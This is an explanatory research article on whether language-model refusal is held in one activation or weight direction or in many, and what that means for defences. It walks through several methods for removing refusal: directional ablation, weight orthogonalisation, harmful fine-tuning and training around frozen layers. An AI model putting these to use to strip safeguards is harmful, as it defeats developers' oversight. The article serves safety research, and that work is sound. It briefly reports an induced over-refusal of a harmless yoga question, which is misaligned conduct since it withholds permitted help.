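# Is a language model's safety training held in one direction of its weights or in many, and what does the answer mean for defences?

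## Background: refusal, weights and the ways refusal is lost

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Developers train most chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. The refusals depend on the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that also hold its grammar, facts and arithmetic skill. Anyone who can change the weights can therefore change the refusals, and since 2023 researchers have shown that small changes are often enough.

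Researchers disagree about what the fragility of safety training means. Some place safety in one or a handful of the billions of directions in which the weights can vary. Others find directions that lead to harmful behaviour almost everywhere they look. The disagreement matters in practice because many defences pick out certain directions and protect them.

### From text to activations

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. These lists pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both parts work mostly by multiplying lists by weight matrices, which are rectangular tables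 of learned numbers. Each entry in the resulting list is a weighted sum of the old entries.

Each layer computes a result and adds it to the list of numbers it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. In the paper's terms, a layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by one matrix, and "writes" to it by multiplying the result by another matrix and adding the product back. The stream at one token may be a few hundred numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a signal that marks a request as harmful can arise midway through the network and still affect the answer.

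After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream at the latest token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which the model turns into probabilities for the next token. A refusal begins when the tokens of a phrase like "I cannot" outscore the tokens that would open a compliant answer. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) builds a defence on this last step.

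A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. They change with every input, and activation space contains every combination of values they could take. Weight space is far larger. It has one dimension for each weight, which is a number the model learned in training, and each point in it is a complete model. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, moves the model from one point in weight space to another.

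### Directions, rank and LoRA

A vector is a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, and scaling it down to length 1 gives its direction, (0.6, 0.8). Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when the products of their matching entries add up to zero, as with (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Projecting a vector onto a direction keeps only the part that lies along it. The projection of (2, 1) onto (0.6, 0.8) is (1.2, 1.6), and the remainder, (0.8, −0.6), is orthogonal to that direction. Removing a vector's component along a direction leaves only the remainder. A subspace contains every vector that can be made by scaling and adding a given set of directions, and its dimension is the number of independent directions in that set. For example, a flat sheet through the origin is a two-dimensional subspace of ordinary space.

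Researchers study directions in the residual stream rather than its individual entries because the individual entries are not special. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

In a high-dimensional space, two directions picked at random are almost always nearly orthogonal. In GPT-3's residual stream, which has 12,288 dimensions, their typical overlap is about 0.009, where 1 would mean that they coincide. In the weight space of a model with eight billion weights, it is about 0.00001. By this reasoning, a weight change made for one purpose should hardly affect anything unrelated.

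The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs span. A rank-one matrix takes the dot product of the input with one vector, a, and multiplies another vector, b, by the result. If a = (2, 1) and b = (1, 3), the input (1, 1) gives 3 × (1, 3) = (3, 9), and the input (1, −2), which is orthogonal to a, gives zero. This matrix is written baᵀ, and adding a matrix of this form to a weight matrix is called a rank-one update.

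Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece has a size, an input direction and an output direction. The input directions are orthogonal to one another, and so are the output directions. For example, a matrix that triples the first entry of a two-entry vector and multiplies the second by 0.1 has two pieces, of sizes 3 and 0.1, and dropping the smaller one barely changes what the matrix does. Decomposing the difference between two models' weight matrices shows whether a few directions account for most of the change.

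*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a fine-tuning method that freezes each original matrix W₀ and trains only an addition to it, so that the model uses W₀ + BA. The matrix B has r columns and A has r rows, so the change has rank at most r. For a square matrix of GPT-3's width, a rank-one change has 24,576 adjustable numbers instead of about 151 million, and Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can suffice for ordinary tasks. Many of the experiments on refusal use LoRA. A low rank does not tie the training to a particular direction, because A and B are both trainable and the update can turn towards whatever direction reduces the error fastest.

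### How a model learns to refuse, and how it stops

Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous corpus, does not make it refuse harmful requests reliably. The developer trains it to do so by fine-tuning. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey, describes two usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained on requests paired with answers. *Antibody* (2026), a paper about a defence, gives the example of a question about making a bomb, paired with "Sorry, I cannot help you". In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer rewards the kinds of answer that human raters preferred.

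Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write supervised fine-tuning as a search for the change Δθ to the current weights θ that makes the target answers most probable given the requests. The formula has no term for safety, so the same procedure teaches a model to refuse or comply with the same requests, depending on the target answers.

The most precise way to remove refusal from a model's weights is to edit them directly, without training. Someone uses the model's activations to find the direction associated with refusal, then changes the weight matrices so that they add nothing along that direction to the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, call this weight orthogonalisation and show that it is equivalent to directional ablation, which removes the direction's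 component from the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged.

Harmful fine-tuning is further training on data that includes harmful answers. The attacker only supplies examples and doesn't need to know where refusal is located in the weights, because the training procedure determines the direction in which the weights change. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, comply with nearly any harmful instruction. The category has no sharp boundary, since they also wrote a small dataset with no openly toxic content, meant to make a model put obedience first, and it had much the same effect.

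Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data are harmless and there is no attacker. This can happen, for example, when a developer adapts a model to tutor pupils in mathematics. Qi and colleagues saw this side effect with widely used instruction datasets, though it was smaller than with harmful data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that refusal fell much more sharply than accuracy on a science test. Some harmless datasets have little effect. In tests that Huang and colleagues describe, training only on the sentiment of film reviews hardly changed the harmfulness of the answers. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), Springer, Lee and colleagues treat the side effect as their central puzzle, because random directions are nearly orthogonal, which suggests that it should be rare.

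### Who controls the training

What attackers and defenders can do depends on who holds the weights. Under fine-tuning-as-a-service, a company keeps the weights, trains the model on a dataset the customer uploads, and hosts the result. The customer can't edit the weights directly and can influence the model only through the data. In Huang and colleagues' threat model, the company controls the training algorithm and all its settings, and may filter the data customers send. Customers may include harmful examples deliberately, but Huang and colleagues consider it more common for customers to include them because they never checked their data.

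Huang and colleagues say that repeating the safety training after every fine-tuning job costs too much and can spoil the performance the customer wanted. Filtering the customer's data lets some harmful examples through. The moderation model they tested, which labels text as harmful or harmless, missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. Lu and colleagues assume a weaker defender, who cannot inspect the customer's data and has only a few harmful requests of its own.

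OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had not used it before. Active customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027, according to a notice quoted by a user in the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*. Other services give customers more control than the research usually assumes. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a platform on which customers fine-tune models of up to a trillion parameters and write the training loop themselves, including the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. A defence that modifies the loss is hard to apply on such a service, because the customer writes the loss.

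With released weights, also known as open weights, anyone can download the model and change it. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Few Steps Further* that the defender acts once, before release, while the attacker controls every update afterwards, including the data, the loss, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) and the length of training. The attacker can also edit the weights directly. Any protection has to be in the weights themselves and survive whatever changes the attacker makes. But a model that complies with every request is of little use to the attacker if it has lost its competence. A defence can therefore aim either to keep the model from learning harmful answers or to make that learning ruin its general ability.

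### Measuring the loss of refusal

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse. The simplest way to compute it is to search each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", but this counts gibberish as a success for the attacker. Arditi and colleagues therefore pair their phrase search with a second model that judges whether the answer is unsafe. To compare their attack with others, they use the classifier from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

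A harmful score measures how harmful a model's answers are, but papers use that name, or a similar one, for two incompatible scales. Lu and colleagues, like many other papers on defences, report the percentage of answers that a moderation model flags as harmful. Qi and colleagues instead had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful, and reported the average over 330 requests in 11 prohibited categories. They also reported a harmfulness rate, the share of answers that received a 5.

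An average rating can't be converted into a harmfulness rate, or the reverse. Ten answers all rated 3 have the same average as five rated 1 and five rated 5, but the harmfulness rate is 0% for the first set and 50% for the second. Huang and colleagues note that some authors call a rating on the five-point scale an attack success rate, so readers can't rely on the label to tell which measure a paper used.

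Small differences in percentage scores also deserve caution. Lu and colleagues and several other teams score answers using the moderation model with the 3.64% false-alarm rate. If it raised false alarms at that rate on models' answers, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still score nearly 4%.

Harmfulness alone is not enough to judge a defence, because a model that has learned nothing from its new data will also keep refusing. Studies of fine-tuning services therefore report accuracy on the customer's task as well as the harmful score, and studies of released weights track general capability.

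### If one direction is guarded

A developer who finds a direction in weight space along which movement destroys refusal can remove the component along it from every training update. This does not change updates orthogonal to that direction. In a model with eight billion weights, blocking a thousand directions still allows movement in the other 7,999,999,000 dimensions. Movement in most of those dimensions might not affect refusal, so the count alone does not show whether the defence would fail.

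Springer and colleagues argue that safety depends on a small subspace of the weights, where even slight changes do great damage. Lu and colleagues argue that paths to harmful behaviour exist throughout weight space, including in directions at right angles to those a defence restricts. Both could be right if refusal is most sensitive to changes along a few directions but can also be removed along many others by longer or more deliberate training. A defence that protects only the few sensitive directions would then prevent much accidental damage but fail against an attacker who trains around it.

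## What "one direction" means in activations and in weights

Researchers who say that refusal depends on one direction usually mean a direction in the residual stream, not in weight space. Many different weight changes can act on that direction.

### Directional ablation as a change to the weights

Let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The component of an activation x along r is r(rᵀx), and directional ablation subtracts it, so that x′ = x − rrᵀx. The version for weights treats a matrix in the same way:

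W′ = W − rrᵀW = (I − rrᵀ)W

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Whatever input W′ receives, its output has no component along r.

Arditi and colleagues apply the formula to every matrix that writes to the residual stream: the embedding matrix, the position embedding matrix in models that have one, and the output matrices of each layer's attention part and MLP. Output biases, the constant vectors that some layers add, need the same treatment. The proof that this matches ablation of the activations goes layer by layer. The edited embedding starts the stream with no component along r, and no edited layer adds one, so ablation has nothing to remove. Leaving out a single matrix breaks the proof, because that matrix could put the direction back.

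A model with 32 layers has 65 such matrices, counting the embedding. The change to each one is a rank-one update baᵀ, with b = −r and a = Wᵀr, so the output direction is the same for every matrix but a differs. The update can alter all 16.8 million entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, but the overall change is small. Removing one of 4,096 orthogonal output directions removes, on average, 1/4,096 of the sum of the squared entries, so the Frobenius norm of the change is typically about 1/64 that of the matrix.

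### Thousands of weight directions for one output direction

Ablation is only one of the updates that write purely along r. All of them have the form raᵀ, where a can be any vector of length d_in, the length of the matrix's input. These updates therefore form a subspace with d_in dimensions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is 4,096 dimensions out of 16,777,216. Arditi and colleagues note that d_in is the width of the hidden layer for an MLP's output matrix and the size of the vocabulary for the embedding. In a 32-layer model whose residual stream is 4,096 wide and whose MLPs are four times as wide, the updates that write only along r span about 655,000 dimensions of weight space, even without the embedding.

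Springer and colleagues reach the same count from the gradients, which measure how the loss changes with each weight. For one training example, the gradient of a matrix is a rank-one matrix δvᵀ, where v is the input and δ measures how the loss changes with the output. They prove that if every δ on safety data lies in a subspace of k dimensions, the gradients span at most k × d of the d² dimensions of a d by d matrix. They call this low-rank because, when k is 1 and d is 4,096, it is at most 4,096 dimensions out of 16.8 million. A defender who had to find and block each dimension separately would still have thousands to deal with in every matrix.

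Even more updates are possible if they only have to produce the same outputs on particular texts. An update ΔW changes the output for an input x by ΔWx, which is a vector of 4,096 numbers. A hundred independent inputs therefore put 409,600 conditions on an update with 16.8 million entries, so the update can still vary in more than 16.3 million dimensions without affecting any of those outputs. If a hundred activations have lost their component along r, we can infer very little from them about which weight change removed it.

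### A two-by-two example

Let W be the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let the input be x = (1, 1). The output Wx is (2, 1). Suppose the model refuses whenever the first coordinate of the output exceeds 1. Then it refuses this input, and the refusal direction is (1, 0).

With b = (−1.5, 0), an update lowers only the first output. The update b(1, 0)ᵀ changes the top-left entry of W from 2 to 0.5, and b(0, 1)ᵀ changes the top-right entry from 0 to −1.5. Either update changes the output to (0.5, 1), so the model complies.

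These two updates change different entries, so they are orthogonal in weight space. A defence that forbids changes to the top-left entry blocks b(1, 0)ᵀ but not b(0, 1)ᵀ. In activation space, both updates shift the output for x by the same amount in the same direction.

The two updates have different effects on other inputs. For the input (1, 0), b(1, 0)ᵀ lowers the first output to 0.5 and the model complies, but b(0, 1)ᵀ leaves it at 2 and the model still refuses. Directional ablation would set the whole top row to zero, so the first output would be 0 for every input. In a real model, two orthogonal choices of a can both overlap with what harmful requests have in common, just as (1, 0) and (0, 1) both overlap with (1, 1). Updates that use these vectors could both remove refusal for most harmful requests and still affect other texts differently.

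### What the cosine between two updates measures

The cosine between two vectors is the measure of overlap used so far: 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. It works for matrices too, with the dot product taken over all matching entries. For two rank-one updates, that sum splits into two factors:

Σᵢⱼ (b₁ᵢ a₁ⱼ)(b₂ᵢ a₂ⱼ) = (b₁·b₂)(a₁·a₂)

Lu and colleagues derive this product in the theory behind their experiment with random rank-one updates. By the same calculation, the length of baᵀ is the length of b times the length of a. Dividing by the lengths gives

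cos(b₁a₁ᵀ, b₂a₂ᵀ) = cos(b₁, b₂) × cos(a₁, a₂)

If either factor is zero, the updates are orthogonal. In the two-by-two example, the vectors b are identical and the vectors a are orthogonal, so the cosine is 1 × 0 = 0. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so two updates that write along the same r but read along random directions would too. A near-zero cosine between weight updates is therefore not evidence that they affect the activations differently.

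Trained updates sometimes change activations along a single direction. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studies models that draw conclusions their fine-tuning data imply but never state. It compares the vectors that a LoRA update added to the activations at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage on the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1, so the vectors from both texts lay nearly along one line.

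For each of several subject areas, *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) compares a LoRA update trained on that area's data with one trained on the same data plus safety examples, and treats the difference as the area's safety correction. Corrections from different areas had a cosine of only 0.028, but their effect on the activations was largely shared. Repairing an update from an area held out of the study's training moved activations along the shared direction by 36.7 for harmful prompts and only 6.1 for harmless questions.

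One possible explanation, based on the cosine identity, is that the corrections write along similar directions but read along nearly unrelated ones. In matrices a few thousand wide, that would give a cosine of roughly this size, though the cosine alone can't establish the explanation. The result is evidence against defences that estimate one safety subspace in advance and project every update onto it. *You Snooze, You Lose* leaves open that a larger subspace could cover several areas, though it would have to grow with each new one.

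A tiny cosine doesn't guarantee a tiny effect either. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, consider a random change that moves each of D weights by about σ. Its length is about σ√D and its cosine with any fixed direction is about 1/√D. The distance moved along that direction is the product of the two, about σ, however large the model is. With eight billion weights and σ = 0.0001, the cosine is about 0.00001, but the change is nearly nine units long, so it moves about 0.0001 along the fixed direction, the same as in a model with a thousand weights.

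Springer and colleagues' reassuring calculation instead keeps the total length of the change fixed, so high dimension makes accidental damage unlikely. Both calculations are correct. Which one fits a real training run depends on how that length grows with model size.

### How well the two descriptions match

If a weight change is small enough, we can use calculus to compute directly how it shifts the activations. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tried this with a single training step on a Qwen model with half a billion weights. The direction of the shift had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with a separately built true-versus-false vector. That is a strong overlap in a high-dimensional space, but they call the result preliminary.

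Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out when editing a model's activations can replace fine-tuning its weights. For small changes, the two have nearly the same effect, provided the edit comes after the MLP. In their tests, learned edits that vary with the input came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy, on average, while training 0.04% as many parameters.

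Changing weights and editing activations are only partly equivalent. A layer passes on x + F(x), where x is the incoming stream and F(x) is what the layer computes from it. Changing the layer's output weights alters only F(x), whereas editing the activations after the layer acts on the sum. Adila and colleagues show that each method can therefore produce functions that the other cannot. A refusal direction in the activations describes an effect that many weight changes share, so it doesn't identify a particular change, and it may not capture everything those changes do.

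### Four senses of "localised"

Claims that safety is localised rest on quite different experiments, and they mean different things.

| Sense | Claim | Experiment that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Removable | One small edit is enough to take refusal away. | Make the edit and count the refusals. |
| Sensitive | Weight changes along a few directions do most of the damage to safety. | Compare equally long changes in different directions. |
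| Separable | Those directions carry safety and not general ability. | Remove them, then test both safety and general ability. |
| Exclusive | No route to harmful behaviour lies outside those directions. | Block them, then try hard to train harmful behaviour some other way. |

Arditi and colleagues' weight edit is evidence that refusal can be removed. Springer and colleagues study sensitivity, which they define using the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how much the probabilities of a model's answers change when its weights move slightly in a given direction. The sensitive subspace consists of the directions that change these probabilities most.

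*How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) illustrates the search for separable weights. It scores each weight's importance as the weight's absolute value times the size of its input activations. It computes these scores once on safety data and once on ordinary instructions, then selects the weights that rank high for safety but not for usefulness.

Exclusivity is much harder to show because it is a claim about everything outside the chosen set. Failed attacks make it more plausible but can't prove it, and a single successful attack refutes it. In practice, it can hold only against an attacker with stated limits, such as limits on the number of training examples or on which layers training may change.

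### Why a located mechanism can have other routes

In a slightly larger version of the two-by-two model, the first three properties can hold without exclusivity. W outputs h₁ and h₂, and a later layer computes the score c·h₁ + k·h₂. The model refuses if the score exceeds a threshold t. At the start, c = 1, k = 0 and t = 1, so the input (1, 1) scores 2 and the model refuses, as before.

An attacker can remove refusal in this model by changing the top-left entry of W from 2 to 0.5, which disables the detection of harm. If a defender freezes W, the attacker can instead raise the threshold t to 3, above the unchanged score of 2. The attacker can also lower c to 0.4, so that the later layer scales down the detector's output and the score falls to 0.8. After either of these changes, the detector works as well as before, but the model complies.

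Refusal is also separable if the model's useful work depends only on h₂, because the top row of W then serves only refusal. But changing k from 0 to −1.5 lowers the score to 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so a weight that contributes nothing to the original model can still be used to bypass its safety training. The importance score in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* could not have flagged k, because it multiplies by the weight's current value, which is zero.

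As an example of sensitivity, suppose that moving a distance u along one weight direction and v along another causes damage of 100u² + v⁴/10,000, and that refusal fails once the damage reaches 1. The curvature along the second direction is exactly zero at the starting point, so measuring curvature there detects sensitivity only along the first. Yet refusal fails after a move of either 0.1 along the first direction or 10 along the second. If a defence blocks the first direction, an attacker can still defeat refusal by moving a hundred times as far along the second.

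Experiments on real models support this. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) tested freezing the neurons most important for safety before fine-tuning. Freezing helped only when the training set had ten examples and more than half of the neurons were frozen. The paper suggests that this is because fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old mechanism.

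Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested this more directly on six open models from 2024. They removed refusal by training each model on up to 100 harmful examples. Then, while the damaged model was answering, they replaced its activations at one layer with those of the original model. The swap restored refusal when they made it at or beyond a certain depth. A defender might therefore want to protect the layers up to that depth, so they froze those layers and repeated the attack on the rest.

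Freezing did not preserve refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, with 18 of 32 layers frozen, the refusal rate fell from 92–96% to at most 1%, about the same as after an unrestricted attack. The swap now restored refusal at layers 27 and 28, well above the frozen layers, instead of at layer 15. Lu and colleagues had a similar problem with activations. When they held an intermediate layer near its original state during training, later layers rebuilt the harmful output.

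Lee and colleagues also found something like the toy model's raised threshold. They trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless prompts using the original model's activations, and applied it to the damaged models. The classifier still tended to score harmful prompts higher, but the scores as a whole had shifted, so its original cut-off classified no more than 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of 72 tests. The parallel is loose because the cut-off belongs to the classifier, not the model. Models that had never had safety training separated the prompts almost as well, which suggests that the surviving distinction came from pre-training.

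The refusal rate slightly understates how much freezing helped. On all six models, a moderation model flagged fewer answers as unsafe after the restricted attack than after the unrestricted one. Many of the additional safe answers contained no standard refusal phrase, and about two thirds of them gave an explicit legal or ethical warning.

### What a guard on chosen directions requires

A defence that removes a chosen subspace from every training update works only if exclusivity holds, meaning that the attacker can no longer reach any model that gives harmful answers. Evidence that safety is removable, sensitive or separable can help a defender choose the subspace, but it can't show that removing it is enough.

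Some guards cover far more than others. In the two-by-two example, a guard against b(1, 0)ᵀ alone leaves b(0, 1)ᵀ open. Multiplying every update by (I − rrᵀ) blocks both, along with anything else an update writes along r. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this removes 4,096 dimensions of possible updates, and the defender doesn't have to find them one by one. But the guard covers only what updates write along r. Updates of the form brᵀ change how a later matrix responds to a signal along r, and the guard removes only the part of b that lies along r. Lowering c in the toy model is an update of this kind.

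Preventing accidents is easier, since the guarded directions need only include the ones that ordinary training follows. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, with the same 18 layers frozen, on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. When 5% of the data were harmful, the model learned its task and still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests. At 15%, it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing could therefore protect a customer who had overlooked a few harmful examples, but an attacker could include more of them.

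## Whether refusal follows one direction or several in the activations

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights and claimed that one direction controls refusal. Later studies have found other directions that also control it. Whether these make refusal harder to remove depends on how the directions work together. Most of the evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024, many with fewer than 15 billion weights, so it may not apply to today's much larger models.

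### The original experiment

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on samples of harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each sample, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. If the average were (5, 1) for harmful instructions and (2, 1) for harmless ones, the difference would be (3, 0), which lies along the direction (1, 0).

They computed this difference of means at every layer and at several token positions, which gave many candidate directions for each model. They kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little change to the model's other behaviour. This procedure can show that one direction controls refusal, but it doesn't rule out that the rejected candidates also control it.

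Removing the chosen direction made the models answer harmful requests they had refused before, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

The effect varied a lot. On 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, the weight edit raised Qwen 72B's attack success rate from 8.5% to 78.0%. Llama 2 70B's rate rose only from 0% to 4.4% with its default system prompt, a text placed before the conversation that includes safety guidelines. Without the system prompt, the edited model's rate was 62.9%. The system prompt therefore prevented most of the harmful answers even though the edited model could no longer write along the refusal direction, so that direction was not strictly necessary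 for safe behaviour in Llama 2.

The edit did little damage to general ability. For the largest model in each of the five families, the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes topics close to those models refuse, such as misinformation and stereotypes. Overall, the results are strong evidence that refusal could be removed from most of these models, and fairly good evidence that it could be separated from the abilities the benchmarks measure.

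Arditi and colleagues describe their result as more of an existence proof than a study of how best to find the direction. They warn that it may not hold for larger or proprietary models. They also say it is unclear what the direction represents, since it could be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

### Refusal cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

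The optimised directions had smaller side effects. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA before any change, 52.8 after removing the difference-of-means direction and 56.7 after removing the optimised one. Across seven models, optimisation reduced this kind of loss by 40% on average. Some of the damage that Arditi and colleagues saw may therefore have come from an imprecise direction, so refusal may be more separable than their figures suggested.

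Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole sets of refusal directions. They took N orthogonal directions b₁ to b_N, each of length 1, and considered every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least zero and not all of them zero.

In two dimensions, this set is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows. The set is a refusal cone if every direction in it meets the two requirements. A subspace would also allow negative values of λ, but subtracting one refusal direction from another could cancel their effects.

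To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from it and removed them one at a time. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, and this began at fewer dimensions in smaller models. One possible reason is that larger models have wider residual streams, with 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-weight Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-weight one.

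A five-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions, and removing just one of them is often enough to stop refusal. An attacker therefore has more directions to choose from and doesn't have to remove five.

A refusal cone can arise even when later layers respond to only one direction, h. Suppose the model refuses only if at least 60% of the usual signal along h remains. Removing another direction u, whose cosine with h is c, turns h into h − cu, which has a component of 1 − c² along h.

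Now let h lie halfway between two orthogonal directions, b₁ and b₂. Every direction between them has a cosine of at least 0.71 with h, so removing any one of them leaves at most half of the signal, and the model complies. Adding any one of them strengthens the signal. The quarter-plane between b₁ and b₂ is then a refusal cone, even though refusal depends on h alone. The direction b₁ − b₂ lies outside the cone and is orthogonal to h, so removing it has no effect.

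This explanation becomes less convincing as the number of dimensions grows. If h lies midway between five orthogonal directions, its cosine with each is 0.45, and removing one of them leaves 80% of the signal. All five would then work only if losing a fifth of the signal were enough to stop refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues observe that the directions at the edge of a cone tend to fail first, as the simple model predicts, but that doesn't show that refusal in a real model depends on only one direction.

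They also found that different directions worked on different requests. With Gemma 2 2B, they tried several directions from a four-dimensional cone on each harmful request and kept the most successful answer. This worked better than sampling the same number of answers with a single direction removed, although the advantage disappeared with many attempts.

### Orthogonal directions that affect each other

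Removing a direction v from an activation x leaves the component along an orthogonal direction r unchanged, because rᵀ(x − vvᵀx) = rᵀx when rᵀv = 0. This holds only at the point of removal, because later layers compute their outputs from the altered activation, and those outputs may have a smaller component along r.

Suppose one layer writes 2 units along v and a later layer copies the component along v onto r. The stream then ends with 2 units along each direction. If we remove the component along v before the later layer runs, that layer has nothing to copy, and the stream ends with nothing along either direction.

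Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of dependence in real models. They found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-of-means direction. When they removed either direction, the other weakened in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions, λ and μ, are representationally independent over a set of layers if removing either one does not change the cosine between the activation and the other at any of those layers. They added a penalty for such changes to their search, so the directions they found meet the condition only approximately.

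They found several refusal directions that were nearly independent of the difference-of-means direction and of one another. Removing any of them worked much better than removing a random direction, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. On Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together steadily raised the attack success rate, but it took four to beat removing the difference-of-means direction alone.

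Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. In the example with b₁ and b₂, two separate parts of the network could write the two components, and removing one would leave the other in place. The two directions would then be nearly representationally independent but would still contribute to a single signal. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained every direction on the same target answers, which they had produced by removing or adding the difference-of-means direction. They acknowledge that using the same targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

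The result still matters for whether refusal depends only on the original refusal direction, because an attacker can stop many refusals while hardly changing how strongly that direction appears in the activations. A defence that monitors or protects only that direction would miss such an attack.

### When several directions mean several removals

Whether someone has to remove several directions depends on how they combine.

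| How the directions combine | Effect of removing one | Is it necessary to remove several? |
|---|---|---|
| They add up to a score that must pass a threshold. | The score may fall below the threshold. | Often not |
| They form a chain, in which one feeds the next. | Removing the last direction stops refusal. | No |
| Each handles a different kind of request. | Refusal fails for that kind of request. | Yes, unless the directions share a component |
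| Each is a backup for the others. | Refusal continues. | Yes |

We can't tell these cases apart by counting directions. An experiment has to remove the directions one at a time and then together, and compare the results with those from removing a single well-chosen direction. Such experiments mainly test whether refusal can be removed, and they don't measure how sensitive it is to weight changes.

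### A dominant direction and the directions that feed it

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found evidence of a chain. They further trained Llama 3.1 8B, which already had safety training, to refuse jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). They then fitted the linear map that best turned the activations from before this training into those from after it. If W is the map's matrix, W − I describes the change in the activations, and singular value decomposition splits this change into directions ordered by size.

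The largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse, and it responded mainly to harmful subject matter in the prompt. Removing it stopped the fine-tuned model from refusing.

The smaller directions responded to features of particular jailbreaks. One responded to words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and tended to weaken the dominant direction in later layers. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks, and strengthened the dominant direction. Removing a third took away the model's ability to refuse one family of jailbreaks but didn't affect its refusals of the others.

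Pan and colleagues also suppressed most of the smaller directions at once, without directly suppressing the dominant one. Refusals fell again, because the smaller directions help determine how strong the dominant signal becomes. An attacker could therefore reduce refusals by interfering with either many of the smaller directions or the dominant one. Interfering with the dominant direction alone was enough to remove refusal altogether.

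The method captures only what the additional training changed, so it would miss anything the model had already learned, such as how to recognise toxic text. The directions Pan and colleagues found are therefore not a full list of those involved in refusal.

The number of directions also depended on the kind of training. With supervised fine-tuning, one direction accounted for most of the change in the first ten layers. The number then peaked around layer 20 and fell back to one at the last layer. With direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the number kept rising through the last layer. Pan and colleagues suggest that preference pairs lead to more varied outputs.

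*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) finds that varying the opening phrases of the refusal examples can spread refusal over more dimensions. Some defences against ablation use this idea. The paper also finds that training on refusals would push the activations one way along the difference-of-means direction, while training on harmful answers or even random English text would push them the opposite way. If these findings hold, refusal may be close to one-dimensional in many models partly because their developers trained them on nearly identical refusals.

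### The same signal in many layers

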